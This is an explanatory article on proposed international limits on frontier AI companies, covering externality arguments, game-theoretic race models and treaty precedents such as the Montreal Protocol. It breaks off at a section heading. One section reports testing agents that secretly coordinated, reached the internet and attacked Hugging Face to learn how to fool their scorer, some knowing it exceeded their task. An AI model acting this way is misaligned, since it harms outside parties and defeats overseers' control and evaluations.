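# International limits on commercial AI development and competitive racing

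## What would international limits on AI companies restrict, and why are they proposed?

International limits on AI development are agreements between governments, most of them still proposed, to cap, slow or forbid some of the work companies do to build more capable artificial intelligence. They concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies, mostly American and Chinese, compete to build these models. Supporters argue that this competition pushes companies to take risks with the safety of people everywhere, and that a company or country that held back alone would fall behind without making anyone much safer. Opponents expect limits to delay cures and economic growth, reward whoever cheats, or leave a few in control of a powerful technology.

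### Costs that fall on outsiders

Much of the case for limits rests on the economic concept of a negative externality, a cost of an activity that falls on people who neither chose it nor profit from it. For example, a factory owner deciding how much to produce weighs the price of the goods against wages, fuel and materials, but not the dirty air and doctor's bills that the factory's smoke causes next door. Since the owner does not pay those costs, the factory produces more goods, and more smoke, than it otherwise would.

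*What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010), a primer for the International Monetary Fund, described two classic remedies for externalities. The British economist Arthur Pigou suggested in 1920 that governments tax polluters according to the harm they do to others. Ronald Coase showed in 1960 that the parties can sometimes reach a settlement themselves, as when a landlord pays a polluter to cut the smoke and recovers the money in higher rents. Such bargains need clear property rights, low negotiation costs and parties who know the same facts. They don't work for greenhouse gases, because the whole world is harmed by climate change and few mechanisms exist to make those who gain from the emissions pay.

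Faivre and Cen (2026) apply this reasoning to AI in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*. Recent frontier models have made hacking cheaper and easier, so a company that releases one collects the revenue while the victims of attacks pay for losses, insurance and stronger defenses. Faivre and Cen apply the same reasoning to catastrophic risks, such as people losing control of an AI system or using one to make a biological weapon. Both classic remedies are hard to apply to these risks. A Pigouvian tax requires an estimate of the expected harm, which they concede is speculative, and a Coasean bargain would have to include most of the world.

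In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, respondents estimated the chance of a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of risk, assuming business as usual. The survey defined catastrophe broadly, to include either a financial loss above $100 billion or more than a million deaths.

Courts can also make companies pay for the harms they cause, which gives companies a reason to be careful. But liability law is national. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on a free American model. If the chatbot gives false advice, the firm may be liable at home, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. Liability also fails for the worst outcomes because, as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out,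 no one would be left to pay. That paper suggests making developers deposit money before they release a model, which would require an authority that can demand it from all of them.

However, Helbling notes that research usually benefits people far beyond the company that pays for it (a positive externality), and AI may do so on a very large scale. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, delaying it would also harm outsiders. The externality argument is therefore a much stronger case for restraining particular dangerous steps than for restraining the industry as a whole.

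### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The models ran as agents, which carry out long tasks with little human direction. Each agent had to exploit a known flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI had set up the agents to work without internet access and mostly without contact with one another. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and nearly all the tasks that the agents later discussed among themselves were among those 198.

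Agents stuck on these tasks found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared store of software, and then a way onto the internet. The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents used the message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack lay outside their task and took part anyway. The investigators concluded that the main aim was to learn how the automated scorer worked, in order to fool it, rather than to steal the answers. The effort was wasted because OpenAI's scorer did not contain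 the check the agents were trying to get around.

The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and over a thousand long transcripts to read, and they left much of the reading to AI agents that they called often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the text, although METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important without a note. OpenAI and the victim both published accounts that agree with METR's on the broad course of events.

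Much as in the factory example, the harm fell on outsiders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16 before the company knew who was behind the intrusion, describes the clean-up. Staff rebuilt the affected machines, replaced passwords and keys, brought in outside specialists and worked through a log of more than 17,000 events. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only on July 20. OpenAI's products and customer data were unaffected, whereas the agents had reached five datasets belonging to Hugging Face's customers, as Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported. The incident also complicates the case for ever stricter safeguards, because safety filters on commercial frontier models blocked requests from Hugging Face's staff for help with the log. The filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so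 the staff used a freely downloadable model instead.

Nobody was hurt in the attack, and people disagree about what response it calls for. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that more capable agents that are just as prone to misbehave could, within six to twelve months, take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a forecast by the head of Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, though he admits that milder incidents of the same kind have happened at his own company. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sees the attack as the failure of a single firm. He sued OpenAI in November and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety. On that view, ordinary law may be enough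 if its penalties are large enough to deter companies. He is seeking $2,500 per violation from OpenAI, which has committed about $50 billion to computing power for 2026. He is also seeking binding orders and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, which could affect the company more than the fines.

### From chips to release

Frontier models are expensive and slow to make, and each step in making one is a point where a limit could apply.

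AI development begins with compute, the computing power that developers use to train, run or study models. It comes from specialized chips housed in data centers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the compute they use. Governments could restrict chip sales or monitor data centers.

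The next step is the training run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and a program adjusts the strength of the model's internal connections whenever the model makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In a second, shorter stage, developers refine the model, often by rewarding good answers and penalizing bad ones. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A compute cap would apply at this step, setting a legal limit on the computing power used in one training run, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations).

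AI companies also do a great deal of research outside their large training runs, in which staff, and increasingly AI models, try out new methods. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to such experiments rather than to final training runs. A cap on the size of individual runs would not restrict much of this research, and better methods can produce a more capable model from a run within the cap.

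Finally, limits could restrict how companies release models. A company can keep a model for its own staff, let customers use it over the internet, or publish the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) for anyone to download. Once people have copied the weights, the company cannot take them back. Rules on release are the most familiar kind, since governments already regulate products. However, they would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release the research model that drove it.

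Five American developers use the most compute: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. China has several strong companies, but they earn far less. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of the six largest of them at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. Having so few companies to watch would make a limit easier to monitor, but the main difficulty is that most of them answer to two rival governments.

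### Four families of proposal

Limits on activities would forbid or cap specific things companies do, such as training runs above a certain size. The most far-reaching would ban work toward superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at all or nearly all intellectual tasks.

Limits on pace, known as pacing, would slow the growth of AI capabilities while letting development continue. The best-known example is Amodei's plan of September 2026, which starts with one company and ends with global coordination.

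Limits on the reward would reduce what the winner can gain from the work without restricting the work itself. One example is a windfall clause, a binding promise made in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits from AI. Special taxes and public wealth funds have a similar purpose.

Pooled development would replace rival projects with a joint one, under the control of several governments or companies that share the results.

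These families of limits can be combined, but they rest on different views of the danger. People who think certain systems are too dangerous for anyone to build will want a ban, since slower or more widely shared development would still produce those systems. If the danger comes from haste, it may be enough to slow development or reduce the rewards of winning. Much then depends on why competitors hurry and how bad each thinks it would be for a rival to win.

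### Treaty, declaration and pledge

The same limit can take legal forms of very different strength. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. If one breaks it, the others have a legal complaint and may respond, for example by suspending their own obligations, but no world police force will make that state comply. Such treaties generally bind governments, not companies, so each member must also pass a domestic law that its companies have to obey.

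In a political declaration, governments state what they intend to do, but they are not legally bound to do it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes initiatives led by the US and China. The American-led Pax Silica declaration, on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, is nonbinding and had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026. China gathered 29 countries to sign an agreement founding a World AI Cooperation Organization. That agreement is more formal because it sets up an institution, but it does not in itself restrict any company.

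A company can make a pledge on its own, as Anthropic did when it promised to admit embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside the company with access like that of its employees. Companies can usually drop such pledges when they become inconvenient, although public statements about safety carry some legal risk. Part of California's case against OpenAI is that the company misled the public about its practices. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that if competitors agree with each other to slow down, American courts could treat the agreement as an illegal restriction of output. Governments can also invite pledges. Under an American executive order of June 2026, the government asks developers for up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, and the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing.

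National law is stronger than any pledge, but it mostly applies only within a country's borders. If the United States outlawed large training runs on its territory, a laboratory in China could still lawfully conduct them. A country can keep a foreign product out of its own market, but it cannot send inspectors into a data center abroad, and someone could use a model never sold in that country to attack it over the internet. Strict rules may also push companies to move. Faivre and Cen list relocation to lower-tax jurisdictions among the main objections to taxing AI.

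Governments face a problem similar to the factory owner's. A government that restrains its companies gives up income and perhaps a lead over its rivals, while much of the added safety goes to people in other countries. AI-related companies in California attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an August 2026 report cited by the Los Angeles Times. The investment helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. California still sued OpenAI four months after the attack.

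## Why do competitors take risks that all of them would rather avoid?

A careful competitor can lose a race to a careless one, so each has a reason to take fewer precautions than it would otherwise choose, even if an accident would hurt it along with everyone else. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this problem for teams of AI developers, but the model works equally well for countries. It is useful for separating the features that make a race dangerous, though its percentages are not forecasts.

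### The race model

Each competitor has a capability *c* (its talent, money and other resources) and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the competitor with the highest score builds the powerful AI. The winner's *s* is the chance of avoiding disaster.

A competitor gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is enmity, which measures how bad a rival's victory is for the competitor. At an enmity of 0, the competitor does not mind who wins, and at 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

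Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.4, its only rival has 0.2, both know this, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its score (capability minus safety level) would be −0.1. The rival could then win by choosing a safety level just below 0.3, and a nearly 30% chance of success is better than a certain loss. The leader expects this, so it cuts its own safety level to 0.2, where the rival could not overtake it even by dropping every precaution. The chance of disaster is then 80%.

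More generally, if the leader has safety level *s* and a capability lead of *D*, a rival can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *D*. Winning would give the rival slightly less than *s* − *D*, while losing gives it (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking stops being worthwhile once *s* falls to *D*/*e*, so the leader chooses *s* = *D*/*e* when *D* is smaller than *e*, and full safety otherwise. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no competitor can do better by changing only its own choice.

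To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues assume that competitors' capabilities are distributed evenly between 0 and a ceiling *m*. If the ceiling is low, competitors differ little in ability, so cutting corners is the main way to get ahead. With *n* competitors, the leader's average margin is *m*/(*n* + 1), and the average chance of disaster is 1 − *m*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if *m* is no higher than *e*.

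If *m* is 0.5, two competitors with an enmity of 1 face an 83% chance of disaster. Lowering their enmity to 0.5 reduces that chance to 67%. Five competitors with an enmity of 1 face a 92% chance, because the runner-up tends to be closer to the leader in a larger field.

These results are poor for the competitors too. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), which adds a windfall clause to the model, gives a formula for the average payoff. With two competitors and an enmity of 1, each has an expected payoff of about 0.08. If both took full precautions, each would have an even chance of winning safely, for an expected payoff of 0.5. Before they know who is ahead, both would gain from a binding agreement to be careful. Without one, each has a reason to take fewer precautions than the other.

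### What competitors know about each other

The results above assume that everyone knows everyone's capability. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when competitors know only their own capability, and when they do not know even that. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Competitors, enmity and ceiling | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
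|---|---|---|---|
| Two, *e* = 1, *m* = 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| Five, *e* = 1, *m* = 0.5 | 90% | 92% | 92% |
| Two, *e* = 0.5, *m* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Two, *e* = 1, *m* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The risk is always lowest when competitors do not know even their own capabilities, because they cannot tell whether cutting corners would help. Knowing their rivals' capabilities as well as their own can raise the risk further, as in the last row. When capabilities are secret, only weak competitors cut corners, and a weak one wins only if all the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, even a strong leader cuts corners if the runner-up is close behind. At lower enmity, secrecy can be riskier than public knowledge, as the third row shows.

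In this model the highest score always wins, whereas real research involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states building a dangerous military technology and lets the state with the lower score win some of the time. How often this happens depends on a parameter called decisiveness. At a decisiveness of 5, a lead of 0.1 in score wins 62% of the time, and at 50 it wins 99% of the time. At zero, each state has an even chance of winning whatever its score, so both take full precautions. Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because small shortcuts become more likely to determine the winner.

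Luck also changes the finding about information. In the paper's main example, where enmity is 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness is above about 6. In less decisive races, public knowledge is safer because some states learn that they are too far behind for a gamble to be worthwhile.

The atomic bomb is one illustration. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb would work. The United States later tested one although the physicist Edward Teller still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, which calculations had shown to be improbable. This history fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by 1942, so greater certainty may not have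 caused the haste.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when the new technology is a further version of an existing one. That describes much of frontier AI, which suggests that AI races fall at the dangerous end of their range. They also warned that hype about language models could add to the danger by making progress look more certain than it was, and cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. That example now looks outdated, as Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes AI as surpassing human capabilities in one domain after another.

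### Is there really one winner?

In the model, whoever finishes first wins the whole prize. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that competition in AI has no finish line and that a lead soon disappears. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering, and kept quiet about its methods. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model. Diffusion, the spread of a leader's methods and results to those behind it, also happens covertly. Anthropic says that three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models to use in training their own. Customers can also switch easily between rival models.

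If coming second does this little harm, enmity is low and the race is much less dangerous than the figures above suggest. (Gan's 2026 paper *Agreements Have a Clock* includes diffusion explicitly in its model of a US-China pause.) The main exception would be AI that improves itself so quickly that a small lead becomes a lasting one. Arbel and Tokson doubt this will happen, because research usually brings diminishing returns and because chips and electricity would still be scarce. But Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. This gives competitors a reason to fear that a lead might last, though it doesn't prove that one would.

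In the model, fear of a rival's victory is enough to make competitors take risks, because they act on how bad they believe that victory would be. Vice President JD Vance has warned that an American pause could leave the country "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", which would be an enmity close to 1. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which in the model means choosing a lower level of safety, *s*.

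Another objection to statements like these is that talk of a race helps to create one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that the rhetoric could encourage developers to cut corners and could make conflict more likely. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) similarly argues that there is no arms race in military AI, but that believing in one could lead competitors to skimp on testing.

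Some evidence suggests that the belief is exaggerated and that people have promoted it out of self-interest. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that in 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told American intelligence officials that China had begun a huge state project to build human-level AI. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch for government money. China's main AI plan does not mention such a goal, and Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers focus more on several other races, including one for efficiency.

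The missile race of the 1950s shows how much harm a mistaken belief can do. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. In 1961, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Americans learned that they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The build-up continued even after this discovery, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 missiles.

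However, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accept that the rhetoric also reflects real changes in strategy, such as companies competing for scarce researchers. The historian Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Better information about China's aims could lower enmity between governments, but it would not remove the commercial reasons to hurry. Even if China had no wish to race, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still be competing for the same customers and investors.

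### Who suffers, and does safety slow companies down?

The model also assumes that a disaster hurts every competitor equally. Bova and colleagues note that this would be true of an accident that led governments to ban the technology, as well as of extinction. But smaller accidents can hurt mostly outsiders, as the attack on Hugging Face did. A company then has less reason to be careful than the model assumes, so the model underestimates the risks companies will take with accidents of this kind.

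The attack also came from a model still in testing, whereas Armstrong and colleagues count only the risk from the winner's finished AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that in a version where the loser's precautions also matter, each state takes fewer precautions because its rival receives part of the benefit. They also found that if some states mind a disaster less than others, their more careful rivals cut back on safety as well.

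The assumption that safety work always slows a company down is the one most open to challenge, because customers dislike unreliable products and some safety work therefore helps a company compete. Anthropic has built its strategy on this idea, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". It publishes safety techniques that others can adopt, and it uses good practices to attract staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this.

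Some measurements support this optimism. *AI has been a race to the bottom towards alignment*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, reports that an automated tester found less and less misbehavior in new models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI during 2025. The exception was xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. These gains came during intense competition, which is hard to reconcile with a theory in which rivals only ever undercut each other on safety.

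But the exception matters, because in a race the winner's safety level counts, not the average. The essay *Don't rely on a race to the top* similarly argues that competition can push companies to improve without stopping every one of them from acting dangerously. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's example caused the improvement. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) points out that pressure from regulators could also explain why rivals have adopted similar safety policies.

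Anthropic itself has yielded to pressure. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported in March that the company had narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that could cause a catastrophe. Amodei concedes that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real" and that a leading company, whose example has the most influence, also speeds up the whole field. By September he had concluded that setting an example was not enough and that companies also needed to slow down. Competition seems to encourage the kinds of safety that customers notice, but it does much less to encourage precautions against rare disasters, which take time and mostly benefit other people.

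### What a limit has to change

In the race model, a limit can work by reducing enmity between competitors, reducing their number, or preventing them from choosing a low safety level.

Reducing enmity means making losing less painful. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. Enmity also matters in other models. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a lagging state that is only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But reducing enmity lowers the risk only gradually. With two competitors and *m* at 0.5, cutting enmity from 1 to 0.1 still leaves a 19% chance of disaster.

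Mergers and joint projects reduce the number of competitors, but going from five competitors to two lowers the risk only from 92% to 83%. A joint project that also gave its members common aims would lower the risk more, because it would reduce enmity too.

A minimum safety level is the most direct remedy. If every competitor had to choose at least 0.9, the chance of disaster could not exceed 10%, regardless of how many competitors there were or how much they feared one another. But the rule has to cover everyone who could win. Suppose it binds only the leader in the earlier example, whose capability is 0.4. The rival with 0.2 can then win with a safety level just below 0.7. The chance of disaster falls from 80% to about 30%, but the leader loses, so it has little reason to accept the rule. If there is also a second unregulated competitor, with a capability of 0.15, the two unregulated competitors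 race each other and the chance of disaster rises to 95%, which is worse than with no rule.

No government can set *s* directly, because nobody knows how to measure a model's chance of causing a disaster. A treaty would have to regulate things inspectors can observe, such as the size of a training run or the tests a company does before release.

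## Which treaties already limit profitable business, and what made them work?

Governments have agreed several times to limit profitable industries across borders. The most successful agreement is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which ended nearly all production of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. *From Particles to Policy* (2026), a paper about coordinating attempts to cool the planet with reflective particles, credits much of this success to a choice about what to measure. Countries had to limit the tonnes of chemicals they produced and used, which officials could count, rather than promise a particular thickness of the ozone layer.

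### The ozone treaty

In the early 1970s scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could damage the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. A 1985 treaty committed governments only to research and cooperation. The Montreal Protocol added binding cuts. Its members later tightened these into a near-total ban and extended the controls to about 100 substances. Developing countries had to meet the same final limits as rich ones but were given more time.

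The treaty limits each country's production and also its consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. The economist Scott Barrett (2008) explains in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that if a treaty limited only production, factories could move to countries outside it and sell their chemicals back to members. He calls this problem leakage.

Japan, France, Italy, Britain and the Soviet Union, all major producers, resisted the limits at first, while Canada, Finland, Norway, Sweden and the United States regulated early because their citizens were worried (Jehn 2026). The big companies backed a phase-out only after they had found substitutes, which the American company DuPont was well placed to sell. The treaty then gave companies a reason to keep looking for substitutes. Barrett's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (Policy Exchange, 2009) describes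 how a panel that includes industry experts reviews the alternatives for each use, such as refrigeration or fire protection. Once a good alternative exists, members can phase out the old chemical, so companies know that a new invention will find a market.

Rich members cover developing countries' extra costs through the Multilateral Fund, set up in 1990. The fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that governments had pledged $5.14 billion by 2025 and that the fund had paid out $3.90 billion. Money has since become harder to raise. The treaty's experts estimated that developing countries would need between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). In November the members settled on $695 million, nearly half of it left over from earlier years, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*.

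Some producers have cheated. Production of CFC-11 for most uses should have ended by 2010, but air samples showed that emissions rose between 2012 and 2017. Eastern China accounted for about 60% of the increase, according to *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021*, and the likeliest explanation is illegal production. Emissions fell again after the discovery led China to crack down. The treaty's committee on violations usually helps countries return to compliance. Members did not suspend any country's trading rights until November 2025, when they barred North Korea from trading in HCFCs, replacement chemicals that members are now phasing out too.

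Despite these lapses, countries have eliminated 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, as KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports. The ozone layer should recover by 2066, according to IGSD's *Montreal Protocol’s Kigali Amendment 10th Anniversary* (2026).

### Why countries joined and stayed

No higher authority can force a country to join a treaty or comply with it, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that its terms make joining and complying each party's best choice. The main obstacle, as Barrett describes it in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, is that when other countries cooperate, each country does even better by enjoying the benefits and leaving the costs to them.

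A simple example shows how severe this problem can be. Suppose each of 100 countries can make a cut that costs it 3.5 and brings a benefit of 1 to every country, including itself. If all of them cut, each gains 96.5. But even a treaty with five members is unstable. Each member gains 1.5 by staying but would gain 4 by leaving, because the remaining four would still find the cuts worthwhile. A treaty of four is stable, because if one member left, the other three would stop cutting and everyone would get nothing. Each of the four gains only 0.5, while the other 96 countries gain 4 each without cutting.

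Trade measures can change this outcome. Suppose that every member refuses to trade with outsiders in the relevant goods, and that each refusal lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.1. If there are ten members, an outsider still does better by staying out (9, against 7.5 if it joins). With more than 25, it does better by joining, and the advantage grows with each new member. When 99 countries have joined, the last outsider gets 89.1 but would get 96.5 by joining. The hard part is reaching the tipping point. After that, countries mainly need confidence that others will join. Barrett (2016) considers the international system very good at this kind of coordination but very bad at enforcement.

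The Montreal Protocol worked in much the same way. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, members had to ban imports of the main controlled chemicals from non-members from January 1990. They also agreed to restrict trade in products that contained the chemicals. Only 46 countries ratified at first, but they included all the major producers, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. As more countries joined, the market open to outsiders shrank. Eventually the remaining countries had almost no choice but to join, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. India, which had planned to expand its CFC production, resisted at first but joined in 1992, after the members had created the fund.

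A threat like this works only if other countries believe it. Barrett argues that this one was credible because carrying it out would have helped the members, by stopping their industries from moving abroad. The threat was enough to bring countries in. The fund also helped, because it left developing countries no worse off for joining and so made the punishment for staying out look fair. The members had also planned to restrict goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, but experts concluded that this was not feasible.

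The 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases shows what happens without such incentives. Canada promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but by 2005 they were about 30 percentage points above that target. The penalty for missing a target was a larger cut in the next period, but a country could refuse to join that period or insist on a generous new limit first. Barrett doubts that tougher penalties alone would have solved the problem, because countries that fear punishment tend to demand weaker commitments.

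### Bans on whaling and Antarctic mining

Whalers killed nearly three million large whales in the twentieth century. Governments set catch limits through the International Whaling Commission, but the Soviet Union killed about 180,000 whales without reporting them. In 1982 the commission voted 25 to 7 to halt all commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. Nobody compensated the whalers. Most whaling countries had already given up whaling by then, because there were few whales left to catch and cheaper oils had replaced whale oil.

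A member of the International Whaling Commission can exempt itself from the ban on commercial whaling by formally objecting to it. Norway objected, and its whalers still kill several hundred minke whales a year. Japan also objected, but withdrew its objection after the United States threatened to bar its fishing fleet from American waters. It continued whaling under permits for scientific research, although the International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that its Antarctic program did not qualify as research. In 2019 Japan left the commission and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Catches are still far below their peak, and several whale populations have grown strongly.

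The ban on mining in Antarctica met even less resistance. In 1988 governments finished negotiating a convention that would have allowed mining under supervision, but Australia and France refused to ratify it. In 1991 the Antarctic Treaty countries adopted a ban instead, with an exception for scientific research. No company had mined there, and the ice and distance made profits unlikely, so nobody needed compensation. The treaty's voting members can inspect one another's stations at any time, and no commercial mining has taken place. From 2048 any of them can call for a review, but they cannot lift the ban without replacing it with binding rules on mining.

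Whaling was a declining business, and Antarctic mining had not begun. A ban on superintelligence would resemble the Antarctic ban in that it would come before anyone was selling the product. But investors have already put a lot of money into companies trying to build superintelligence, whereas hardly anyone had invested in Antarctic mining.

### Rules for tobacco and chemicals

Other treaties let a large industry keep operating but restrict some of what it does. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention, in force since 2005, commits its 183 parties to measures such as health warnings, smoke-free workplaces and limits on advertising, and encourages them to raise tobacco taxes. Tobacco companies lose sales, and smokers pay the taxes. Governments report on their own progress and face no penalty for falling short. The United States signed the convention in 2004 but has never ratified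 it.

About a third of the world's adults used tobacco in 2000, and about a fifth did in 2024, but whether the WHO tobacco convention caused the decline is less certain. A 2019 study led by Steven Hoffman in The BMJ found no significant evidence that the convention had sped up the worldwide fall in cigarette consumption. The convention did give governments legal support. When the cigarette maker Philip Morris challenged Uruguay's packaging rules, an arbitration tribunal drew on the convention in ruling for Uruguay in 2016.

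The Chemical Weapons Convention is closer to what an AI treaty might need, because it regulates what private companies do. It took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Many ingredients of chemical weapons also have ordinary uses in plastics, pesticides or ink, so the convention sorts chemicals into lists by how dangerous and how commercially useful they are. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous group, which includes nerve agents. Companies that handle more than certain amounts of chemicals on the other lists must declare this to their government, which passes the figures to an international organization in The Hague. The threshold for phosgene, a First World War gas now used to make plastics, is 30 tonnes a year.

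Before the pandemic, inspectors visited about 240 industrial sites a year. Companies may cover equipment or documents that would reveal trade secrets, as long as they satisfy the inspectors in some other way. Member governments pay for the organization, and companies pay for their own record-keeping. Since 2000 the convention has also barred members from trading chemicals on the second list with non-members, a measure much like the ozone treaty's. The main American chemical industry association campaigned for the United States to ratify, warning that its companies could otherwise lose up to $600 million a year in exports.

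By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared. The convention has worked less well against governments that lie. Syria joined in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons, and the other members did not suspend its voting rights until 2021. Any member can demand an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, but none has ever done so. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which compares several security agreements, concludes that an AI agreement would need strong verification too. It also finds that the institutions behind such agreements often reserve seats for the most powerful or technologically advanced countries. The chemical convention does this for countries with large chemical industries.

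### The minimum tax and the American exemption

The global minimum tax limits how much companies can gain from their business but doesn't restrict the business itself. Multinational companies with annual revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country where they operate. The tax is a set of common rules rather than a treaty. More than 130 countries and territories agreed on the rules in 2021, and each then had to write them into its own law.

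Suppose a company makes a profit of €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. Under the 15% global minimum tax, it owes another €10 million, leaving aside an allowance for staff and buildings. The low-tax country can collect that money first, then the company's home country, then other countries where the company operates. This makes the rule close to self-enforcing, because a tax haven that doesn't collect the extra tax loses the revenue to countries that do. The OECD, the organization of mostly rich countries that hosted the negotiations, estimated that the tax would raise between $155 billion and $192 billion a year.

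The United States then obtained an exemption. President Trump rejected the deal in January 2025, and Congress considered extra taxes on investors from countries that applied it to American companies. Congress dropped the idea after the other members of the G7 group of rich democracies agreed to exempt those companies from part of the system. In January 2026 the wider group of 147 countries and territories adopted the exemption. Neither the home-country rule nor the backstop now applies to multinationals with American parents, on the grounds that the United States has its own minimum taxes. These companies must still pay any minimum tax a country charges on profits made within its borders.

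The rule could put pressure on Bermuda, but not on a country powerful enough to threaten retaliation. An AI agreement would face the same difficulty from the start, because most of the leading AI companies are based in the United States.

### Profits from the seabed

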